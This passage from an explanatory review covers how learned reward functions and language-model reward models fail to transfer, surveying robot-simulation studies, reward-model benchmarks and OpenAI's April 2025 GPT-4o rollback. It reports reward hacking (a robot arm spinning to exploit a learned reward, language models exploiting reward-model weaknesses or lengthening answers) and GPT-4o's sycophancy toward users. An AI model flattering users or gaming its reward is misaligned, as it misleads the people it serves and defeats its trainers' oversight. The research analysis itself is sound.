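| Serving | Pearson | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.26 | −0.21 | 1.00 |
| Serving | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.28 | −0.17 | 1.00 |

The spread of the correlations matters as much as their averages. In navigation they ranged from almost perfect to clearly negative, and where they were negative, estimates that did well in training tended to do badly in the test. Someone who has learned a reward in one instance cannot tell from the training score which case applies.

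Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the correlations for both navigation and driving as weak. That seems fair for navigation, but not for the driving rankings, which have a mean correlation of 0.76 and a median of 0.83. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.76 would mean that the better of two estimates in training is also the better one in the test about 78% of the time, compared with 65% for navigation and 80% for serving. Training reward was therefore almost as useful for choosing between two estimates in driving as in serving.

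Driving probably has a lower Pearson coefficient because the relationship between training and test rewards is curved. In two of the five driving instances that Wilde and Alonso-Mora plotted, nearly all the estimates were close to optimal for four of the five users. Suppose five estimates have training rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and test rewards of 0.1, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 1. The estimates rank in the same order in training and test, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.74 because almost all the increase in test reward is between the first and second estimates.

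It is less clear why serving transfers so well. Alignment of the estimated weights predicted relative reward about as well in serving as in the other tasks, with a mean Pearson correlation of 0.45 in serving, 0.45 in driving and 0.41 in navigation. This suggests that the serving instances resemble one another more. If much of the reward depends on which drink the robot picks, an estimate that favours the wrong drink will lose reward wherever the plate and the stove are. In navigation, moving the goal or the people can change which features the robot has to trade off. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment didn't vary the similarity of the instances separately. Serving also had bad cases, which pull its mean well below its median.

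Training reward predicted test reward better than alignment did in five of the six comparisons (two coefficients in each of three tasks). The exception was the ranking coefficient in navigation, which was 0.45 for training reward and 0.50 for alignment. Measuring reward in a single instance is an unreliable test, but comparing weights instead would not have been better.

The correlations don't measure how much users lose. If every estimate earns between 0.97 and 1 in a test instance, the user loses at most 3% even when the correlation is low. The correlations are also computed over random estimates, whereas a learner tries to return one with a high training reward. A user would most want to know how badly an estimate that scores, say, 0.95 or more in training can do in the test, and a correlation across all 100 vectors doesn't show that.

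### Training a new agent on an old reward

A neural reward function can fail even when the environment hasn't changed. In the usual procedure, an agent trains on the current reward function, a person compares pieces of the agent's behaviour, the algorithm refits the reward function to the answers, and the cycle repeats. Researchers mostly judge the result by how well this agent behaves at the end. But this agent has learned from a sequence of reward functions, and an agent trained only on the final one may not learn the task.

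McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the final reward function and training a new agent, the relearner, on it from scratch. They call the original agent the sampler. Their main test was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A simulated user compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step fragments, choosing between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's total training length, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten reward functions and trained five relearners on each.

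Training the samplers for longer improved them but made the learned reward functions less useful for training relearners. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because of the fragments the user compared. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so nearly all the fragments had high reward, whereas with 1 million steps they covered the whole range of rewards. A relearner starts by moving at random, and a reward function fitted mostly to good running has had little data on how to get from random movement to running well. Longer training did not have this harmful effect when they tried the same thing in a small gridworld.

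Learned rewards failed in a different way in a gridworld with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the true reward is for staying in the inner room. Samplers mostly stayed inside, so the user rarely compared anything that happened outside, and little constrained the rewards the neural network gave those cells. Sometimes it gave a cell outside a higher reward than any cell inside. Some relearners trained on a single network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The networks tend to make different errors where they have no data, so averaging reduces the mistakenly high rewards. The samplers performed about the same either way, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the improvement.

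These tests kept the environment the same, so they don't directly measure transfer to new instances. But an agent learning in a new instance will usually also start with poor behaviour, and will need a reward function that works there too.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that when an agent retrained on a learned reward fails, this kind of test can't separate a bad reward function from bad training of the agent. One way around this is to train a second agent on the true reward and score both agents with both reward functions.

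### Features that only happen to fit

Tien and colleagues included this check in their study of causal confusion, where a learner relies on a feature that correlates with the user's preferences in the data but doesn't cause them. Besides the feeding task, where the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head, they studied an arm that reaches for a target and a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm, using the same number of comparisons for all three tasks.

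| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In reaching and itch scratching, as in feeding, the learned reward function scored the agent that failed higher than the one that succeeded, so the reward function was at fault. In reaching, it gave 45 to the agent trained on it and 3.4 to the agent that did the task properly.

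The reaching arm folded up and spun. Fast rotation had coincided with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. No path in the data included very fast spinning, but the agent could produce it, and the small weight multiplied by a very large speed outweighed everything else in the learned reward.

Tien and colleagues then investigated what makes the problem worse. Removing the features that had no effect on the true reward helped greatly in the reaching task, where performance fell almost linearly as they added more of them back. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the learned reward there depended in the wrong way on signed distance, a feature that does affect the true reward. A learned reward can therefore depend on a coincidental pattern in the data even after every irrelevant feature is removed.

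Hiding a relevant feature was worse. When the reward learner couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts. An agent with the same limited view succeeded in 99% when it trained on the true reward. The limited view was therefore enough to act well, but not to learn what the user wanted.

Errors in the user's answers also made the resulting agents behave much worse, even though the accuracy of the learned rewards stayed high. Tien and colleagues simulated users who chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, who gave less weight to earlier events, who skipped pairs in which both options were poor, or who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Some reward functions with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse agents than others that had learned from less data and reached 98.5%.

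They also measured the EPIC distance from each learned reward to the true reward. Rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the truth than rewards learned from error-free ones when the distance was computed over the behaviour in the training data, but further from it when computed over the behaviour that agents produced after optimising the learned rewards. Which reward looked better therefore depended on the coverage distribution, which the EPIC regret bound leaves to the researcher.

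In the itch-scratching task, more data, a larger network, perfect answers, full observation and the removal of irrelevant features still left the robot unable to scratch. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added a ready-made feature showing whether a scratch had taken place. They also tried penalising the agent for leaving the range of the training data, but it exploited the penalty term and did even worse.

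All of these agents trained in the environment where the data came from. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) also changed the instance. Three of the six gridworld tasks in its benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, have different training and test versions. In 90% of training environments, depending on the task, the goal is in its usual place, the correct door is in the upper wall, or the key the agent should fetch is yellow. A learner can therefore predict most of the user's choices from a place or a colour. In the test, the goal and the door can be anywhere and the key can be any colour.

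Chen and colleagues compared ordinary preference learning with their own method, which picks the most informative pieces of behaviour and asks the user to sort them into a complete ranking. Their method raised the average return from 3.5 to 7.2 on the task with a moving goal, but only from 10.6 to 11.5 on the key task. On the door task, all four methods tested did badly, with returns between 1.55 and 1.68. The methods differed mainly in how many of the five runs learned the wrong goal altogether, which the averages don't show. With so few runs, Chen and colleagues themselves call the statistical evidence for their method not particularly strong. The method can find the 10% of cases where the usual goal is wrong, but it needs some such counterexamples to choose from. Unlike the Lavaland gridworld, the benchmark doesn't add a kind of terrain that is missing from training.

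A reward function can also be wrong and still transfer well. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict the reward in a gridworld where the agent has to reach a green block. Since the agent covers the block when it arrives, the network learned to give a reward of 1 whenever no block was visible. When they deleted the block from the image, the network gave a reward close to 1 even though the agent hadn't reached it. In a second environment with two blocks, one was always visible, so the network gave about 0 for reaching a block and slightly negative values everywhere else, while the true rewards were 1 and 0. Yet agents trained on the network's rewards did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true ones, because reaching a block still earned a higher reward than not reaching one.

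Michaud and colleagues found something similar in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network computed the reward from the score display. When the display was removed, the network's output became very noisy, but an agent trained on that output still did about as well. These networks learned from the true reward values, which is much easier than learning from choices. The changes to the environment also happened to do little harm. Michaud and colleagues note that if the gridworld contained an object that removed all the blocks, an agent trained on the first network would go straight to it. Inspecting a reward function can therefore reveal that it depends on the wrong thing, but whether this does harm depends on the new instance.

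### Asking users for their reasons

When two features always occur together in the training data, the user could say which one matters. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that adds a short written reason to each choice, such as "because it avoids collisions".

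A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector φ, and a language model, which stays fixed, turns the description of the task and the stated reason into vectors θ and ψ. The reward is φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

This also splits the reward into a part along the reason and a remainder. Training pushes the network to explain the user's choice with the first part. The stricter version also pushes the remainder to be equal for the two trajectories, so that nothing unrelated to the reason can account for the choice. The looser version only pushes the first part to make more difference than the remainder. A further term stops the network from putting the whole reward into the first part.

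In the main experiment, a robot arm has to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube is always red for picking and pulling, and blue for placing and pushing. Hwang and colleagues then swap the colours and measure how often the reward function ranks two trajectories correctly. The table shows accuracy after the swap, averaged over the tasks. "Reasons as an extra target" is a simpler method that trains the network to predict the reason's score as well, without splitting the reward.

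| Input and number of training tasks | No reasons | Reasons as an extra target | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured positions, two tasks | 71% | 71% | 88% | 72% |
| Measured positions, four tasks | 86% | 85% | 88% | 82% |
| Camera images, two tasks | 42% | 55% | 85% | 68% |
| Camera images, four tasks | 71% | 89% | 99% | 99% |

Before the swap, all of these methods were right at least 84% of the time on nearly every task, and usually close to 100%. After it, a network trained only on the pulling task, from camera images and without reasons, was right in 5% of pairs, because it had learned to rank them almost entirely by colour.

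Reasons helped most with camera images, where colour is easy to pick up. With measured positions and four tasks, the strict version was only two percentage points ahead of ordinary preference learning, and it was slightly behind on pulling. Going from two tasks to four had already raised accuracy from 71% to 86% without any reasons. Some of this gain came because the two added tasks were easier, but accuracy on picking also rose, from 60% to 71%. Training on tasks that differ in how colour relates to the preferred choice seems to provide part of the same benefit as reasons.

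ReCouPLe didn't need a reason for every comparison. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, its accuracy on picking after the swap was 78%, compared with 82% when all of them did and 54% for a network that learned this one task without reasons. Accuracy rose to 87% with 16 different phrasings of the reason, and to 91% when the data doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons per task. The methods without the split gained little from more data.

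Hwang and colleagues also tested transfer to an unseen task. They trained on pushing, pushing around a wall, and picking and placing over a wall, and tested on picking and placing with no wall. Accuracy was 66% for the strict version and 63% for the loose one, compared with 55% without reasons and 50% for guessing. The improvement carried over to agents trained on these rewards, but the rewards were still poor, since they ranked about a third of pairs wrongly.

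The reasons in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. In the cube tasks, the reason was always that the cube is larger, which is the information the choices lacked. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from real users may be noisy or costly to collect, and that they have tested the method only in simulation. If a user gave a plausible reason that hadn't driven their choice, the method would train the reward function to depend on it.

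### A reward learned to survive new dynamics

The clearest early success came from learning by demonstration. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would still work after the dynamics changed. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The word "adversarial" refers here to a contest during training and has nothing to do with choosing difficult test instances. A classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent learns to behave so that the classifier can't. The classifier has the form

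D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and f is the function to be learned.

Once the agent matches the expert, an unrestricted f equals the expert's advantage, which measures how good each action is compared with the expert's usual result from that state. The advantage works very well as a reward in the training environment because it marks every action as right or wrong, but it transfers poorly to other environments. If the way around a wall was on the left during training, the advantage still rewards going left after the wall is moved and the way around is on the right.

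Fu and colleagues therefore restrict f to

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of f that depends on how to get somewhere in the training environment. The remaining term, g, depends only on the state and is the reward they transfer. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic and meets a condition on how its states connect. They also prove that a reward that works under all dynamics in their setting must depend only on the state.

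In small random environments with 16 states, the method recovered the true reward. In two harder tests, Fu and colleagues changed the dynamics but kept the reward the same. In the first, a point had to reach a goal behind a wall whose position changed. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant had to walk with its two front legs disabled, which required a different gait from the one in the demonstrations.

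The benchmark site Wizwand has copied the ant scores to a leaderboard, *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*. An agent trained on the state-only reward scored 130. With a reward that could also depend on the action, the same method scored −41, and an imitation method that directly learns the expert's behaviour scored −59. An agent trained on the true reward scored 316. Restricting the reward to states thus allowed the agent to walk where it otherwise failed, but it still scored less than half as much as the agent trained on the true reward. On a related ant test, another Wizwand leaderboard lists TraIRL, a method from 2025, at 3,157 and the expert at 3,591. Both pages are second-hand copies, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

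This approach assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. If a user cares about effort or how roughly the robot moves, g(s) can't express those preferences unless the state records the relevant actions. The true reward in HalfCheetah, for instance, includes a penalty on effort. Fu and colleagues also used demonstrations from an expert that they had trained on the true reward, so their results show that a suitably restricted reward can transfer, but not that a person's choices between paths would be enough to learn it.

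### What simulated users can't show

In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's experiments, the simulated user's true reward is always a weighted sum of exactly the features that the planner uses, with the same weights in every instance. A real person may not be this consistent. For example, someone might want a delivery robot to hurry through an empty warehouse but not through a hospital ward. If the features don't distinguish the two places, even a perfect estimate of the weights from the warehouse would be wrong in the ward. An experiment that fixes the weights in advance can't detect this problem. It also can't detect a preference about something missing from the features, which is a particular risk in a new environment.

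The weights are also artificial. Drawing them uniformly makes a user who cares almost only about jerk as likely as one who balances everything. Real users may cluster in a small region where most estimates transfer well, or in one where they transfer poorly, which would change the average correlations.

Simulating the answers is also still normal practice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, test their method on pandemic policy, insulin doses and highway driving with choices that come either from a known reward function or from a language model that has read a description of the goals. They note that the Bradley-Terry assumption can be limiting, but use it for part of their evaluation. The results of Tien and colleagues suggest that how the answers are simulated matters, since different kinds of error in them led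 to very different agents even when accuracy was equally high.

Failures in simulation are therefore stronger evidence than successes. Human inconsistency can't explain the feeding robot's failure, for example, and real people's answers would be unlikely to fix it. A success may depend on reasons that are always true or a user who never changes their mind. But even the failures don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers decided which features would go together. Hwang and colleagues made every large cube in a task the same colour, and Chen and colleagues put the goal in its usual place 90% of the time. Only measurements in real homes or hospitals could establish how often their data contain coincidences that strong.

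## Evidence from reward models for language models

Unlike the reward functions in the robot simulations, reward models for language models mostly learn from choices about real requests, so their data contain any coincidences in those requests. But nobody knows the true reward for an answer, so every measurement needs a substitute, such as a person's label, an answer that a program can check, or a second model.

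### Prompts, users and new answers

The smallest instance here is a prompt, the request that a language model answers. The available behaviours are all the answers the model could write. Researchers also group prompts by topic or language and compare how well a reward model does in each group.

Treating a group of users as an instance takes more care, because in the transfer problem the environment changes while the user's preferences stay the same. If one user wants long answers and another wants short ones, their true rewards differ, and no reward model that sees only the prompt and the answer can suit both. The test is fair if the prompt makes clear what the user wants. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) contrasted several candidate answers and wrote prompts describing situations in which only one of them was appropriate. The best of 24 reward models picked that answer 49.27% of the time.

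A reward model can also have to score new answers to familiar prompts, because training a language model on a reward changes what it writes. This shift comes from harder optimisation on the same instances. Whether new prompts or new answers matter more depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, it scores answers to every prompt that users send, so it has to handle new prompts itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward model scores only answers to prompts in the training set during this process. After release, the language model answers new prompts without it.

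### Accuracy on unseen and reworded inputs

Reward models are usually evaluated by ranking accuracy, which is how often they score the better of two answers higher. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used set of such comparisons covering chat, reasoning and safety. Within a year, the best models ranked at least 95% of them correctly.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were unpublished requests from real chatbot users. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*.

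Part of the drop may come from the change in format rather than from unseen prompts. Most of the new tests have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly, and makes its mistakes independently, would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones 86% of the time. The format alone could explain almost half of the drop. The subjects are also harder. The top model scored 98% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66% at checking precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

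The two sets of scores agreed less closely for reward models from outside developers than for those that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. This is better evidence of overfitting, because it suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

Rewording gives a cleaner test because the right choice stays the same. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the RewardBench data and tested ten leading reward models. Some transformations imitate ordinary noise, such as typos and paraphrases, while others are adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of correct code. Accuracy fell substantially under both kinds and was often worse than guessing. The most accurate of the seven models that score answers directly no longer ranked first among them under 18 of the 28 transformations.

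One test by Wu and colleagues closely resembles the experiment in which a robot's reward model learned the colour of a cube instead of its size. In the test's maths problems, the right answer always appeared in a typeset box and the wrong one always followed a heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy could drop from over 95% to 73%. The mathematics hadn't changed, so the reward models must have relied partly on the formatting.

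Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model r with an extra penalty,

α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where x is the prompt, y an answer and ỹ a paraphrase of that answer. The penalty is large when two versions of the same answer get different scores. On transformed chat questions, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, although it fell from 93.6% to 90.5% on the originals. The improvement extended to transformations that the model had never trained on. On safety questions, however, accuracy fell both before and after transformation, so the smaller drop there wasn't a real gain.

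*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and uses the model's gradients to search for paraphrases that reverse the ranking. This kind of search can show that reversals exist, but not how often ordinary users would cause one.

Reward models that judge robots from video can also be sensitive to how the instruction is worded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps the robot's behaviour fixed and rewords the instruction. Many general-purpose vision-language models changed their verdict, while models trained specifically to judge robot behaviour were much more stable. Some models were accurate on average but inconsistent across wordings, and others were consistently wrong.

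Accuracy also depends on where the answers come from. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 answers per prompt from a single language model and paired right answers with wrong ones. The questions covered mathematics, science, programming and other subjects where a program can check the answer. Nine reward models, chosen partly for their high RewardBench scores, ranked only 56% to 69% of these pairs correctly. Two answers from the same model are often very similar, and best-of-n sampling and RLHF depend on comparing such answers.

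### From accuracy to the trained model

Frick and colleagues also tested whether such scores predict the quality of a language model trained on the reward. Each of the nine reward models scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer, and a randomly chosen one became the rejected answer. The researchers then trained nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred answers. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

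| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

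The original Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The largest reward model came last.

In this table, accuracy and arena score have a Pearson correlation of 0.60, which falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Accuracy at predicting individual human votes was a better guide, with Frick and colleagues reporting a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. With only nine models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Even that interval is optimistic, because they compared many measures and subjects before finding the best predictors.

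RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. All nine models already scored well, and small differences at the top of a benchmark may reflect tuning, so this result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that the language model can exploit a weakness in any category during training.

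Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling by using 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from one language model on seven standard tests. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The researchers also used reward models for PPO training, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. But PPO gave about the same result as DPO with reward models that had benchmark scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5, so a better score within this range brought little benefit.

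Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse in PPO when they were built from a different base model than the language model they were training, or when they had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. The mismatch in base models had the stronger effect. The mismatch in prompts is close to the two-kitchens example, although the datasets also differed in their answers and labels. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and RLHF results poorly.

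Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this gap. Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but RLHF learns from the differences between them. If a reward model gives four answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the ranking may be perfect, yet the language model has little reason to change. They measure the separation by the reward variance V, the variance of the scores across the answers that the language model currently tends to write. They prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true reward, is at least proportional to

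V^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The variance depends on the answers a particular language model writes, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

To test this, they trained five reward models on different proportions of comparisons between the language model's own answers ("on-policy") and comparisons between answers from an existing dataset ("off-policy"). They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and made a version of it with the scores closer together but the ranking unchanged. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

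| Reward used for training | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the language model more slowly than less accurate rewards. Even the true reward was slower at first than one of the learned rewards. Across the six substitutes for the true reward, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations are partly due to the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues built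 to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters more over time, because with prolonged training on a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

High variance in rewards is useful only when it separates good answers from bad ones. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models often give different scores to equally good answers, and that language models can learn to exploit these differences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also criticises ranking accuracy, for counting every disagreement with the true reward as harmful even though errors affect training in different ways.

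Later experiments also found that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different training results. *R-Align* (2026) separately used two reward models with comparable results on several benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on independent tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise reward scores by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily produce better language models in that study either.

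Two papers report more favourable results. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests whether a reward model's internal representations distinguish six kinds of preference, and reports that performance on this test correlates strongly with the quality of trained language models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its rankings predict the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO better than those of two earlier personalised benchmarks, but the Spearman correlations are only 0.26 and 0.37, respectively. The published values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish 0.37 from zero. Benchmark designers also tend to report that their own benchmark predicts best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

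### Equally accurate models that disagree

If the training data determined the reward, reward models trained on the same data would agree about new answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by varying only the random seeds. They pretrained a language model five times on general text and trained five reward models from each copy, giving 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% at judging summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% at judging a helpful assistant's answers (standard deviation 0.6 points).

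The reward models differed much more about which answer was best. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Models that shared a pretraining run were more similar, but they overrated each other's favourites, scoring them higher than models from other runs did. As RLHF continued, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the language model's answers, especially when training allowed the language model to move far from its starting behaviour.

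The rate at which two reward models disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate, even when the true reward is unknown. If they rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, and the answers aren't equally good, exactly one model is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of such pairs, their average error rate must therefore be at least 15%. The same reasoning applies to best-of-16 sampling. If each prompt has a single best answer and the two models choose different answers for half of the prompts, they miss the best answer on at least 25% of prompts on average. This doesn't determine how much reward is lost, since the chosen answers may be almost equally good.

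Reward models can agree with each other and still be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models gave better results than using one, but some failures remained because all five made the same mistake. For example, they all gave high scores to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

More recent work has found similar disagreement among models whose training varied less. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models shared most of a partly trained Gemma network and differed in their final scoring layers. They still gave substantially different rewards to identical answers, and harmless constant shifts couldn't account for all of the difference. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement to pick the prompts and answers that most need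 a label.

Eisenstein and colleagues mostly tested reward models on new answers to the same kinds of prompts. Their results therefore show that preference data leave the reward undetermined under stronger optimisation, but not how quickly agreement would fall on a new topic.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

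OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, had generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it in live A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called that decision wrong.

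The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

If this had been a plain transfer failure, users would have rated the model highly in the trial and then, by the same measure, poorly after release. OpenAI reports no such fall. The trial used real ChatGPT users, so its instances were already close to those after release, and the signal was misleading even there. The main fault was therefore in the feedback, because a thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at the time, not whether it was good for them. Testing on a larger sample of users would probably have given the same result if scored the same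 way.

Transfer may still have contributed. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that its offline tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch the problem. Agreeableness that does little harm in a coding question could be dangerous when someone is in distress. But OpenAI published no results by topic, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from a change in the prompts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also notes that a single default can't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. Even perfect feedback from one group could therefore lead to the wrong behaviour for another.

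### Working without the true reward

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that developers using RLHF have no true reward from which to compute a distance such as EPIC. When a program can check the answers, developers can compute the closest equivalent to relative reward. In the data of Frick and colleagues, every prompt has at least one right answer among the 32 samples. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a reward model's average relative reward over those samples is the share of prompts for which its highest-scoring answer is right. In programming, many reward models eventually chose worse answers as the number of samples grew, so harder optimisation reduced the true reward. This method can't measure kindness or good judgement, because no program can check them.

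A larger reward model can score any answer, but it may share the smaller model's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues worried about this because both models were trained on the same data, so they added a second judge that wasn't trained on it. Human votes avoid the problem of shared training data, but they may favor answers with the same immediate appeal that misled OpenAI.

Like the robot experiments, this evidence indicates that coverage is important. Which reward looks better depends on the behaviour used for the comparison, as it did with the EPIC distances that Tien and colleagues measured. Razin and colleagues compared five reward models, and the one trained only on off-policy answers had the highest off-policy accuracy and the lowest on-policy accuracy.

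The correlation of 0.87 for best-of-n sampling is higher than the correlations in robot planning, which averaged 0.44 to 0.80. This may be partly because RewardBench 2 averages over 1,865 prompts, which removes much of the chance variation in individual instances, while the robot figures start from the reward in a single training instance. The correlation between one prompt and another could be far lower than 0.87.

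A robot planner that searches perfectly needs only the correct ranking of paths. With that ranking, it gets a relative reward of 1 in every instance, even if the scores are almost equal. Best-of-n sampling also needs only the correct ranking of responses, but RLHF needs both the correct ranking and scores that are far enough apart for the language model to learn from them.

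## Testing on several instances, drawn at random or chosen adversarially

All the results so far depend on which instances and answers the researchers chose to test. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's simplest suggested remedy is to measure reward in several test instances instead of one. A tester can draw these instances at random, which limits how often the estimate fails, or search for the ones where the estimate does worst, which can limit how badly it fails.

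### Random draws

Suppose a company wants to test its kitchen robot's reward estimate. It sets a pass mark, such as a relative reward of 0.9, and draws n kitchens at random from all those where the robot will work. If the estimate falls below the mark in a share p of those kitchens, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this probability less than 5%. After n passes and no failures, the failure rate is therefore at most

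p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is slightly below 3/n.

| Passes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 30 tests raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

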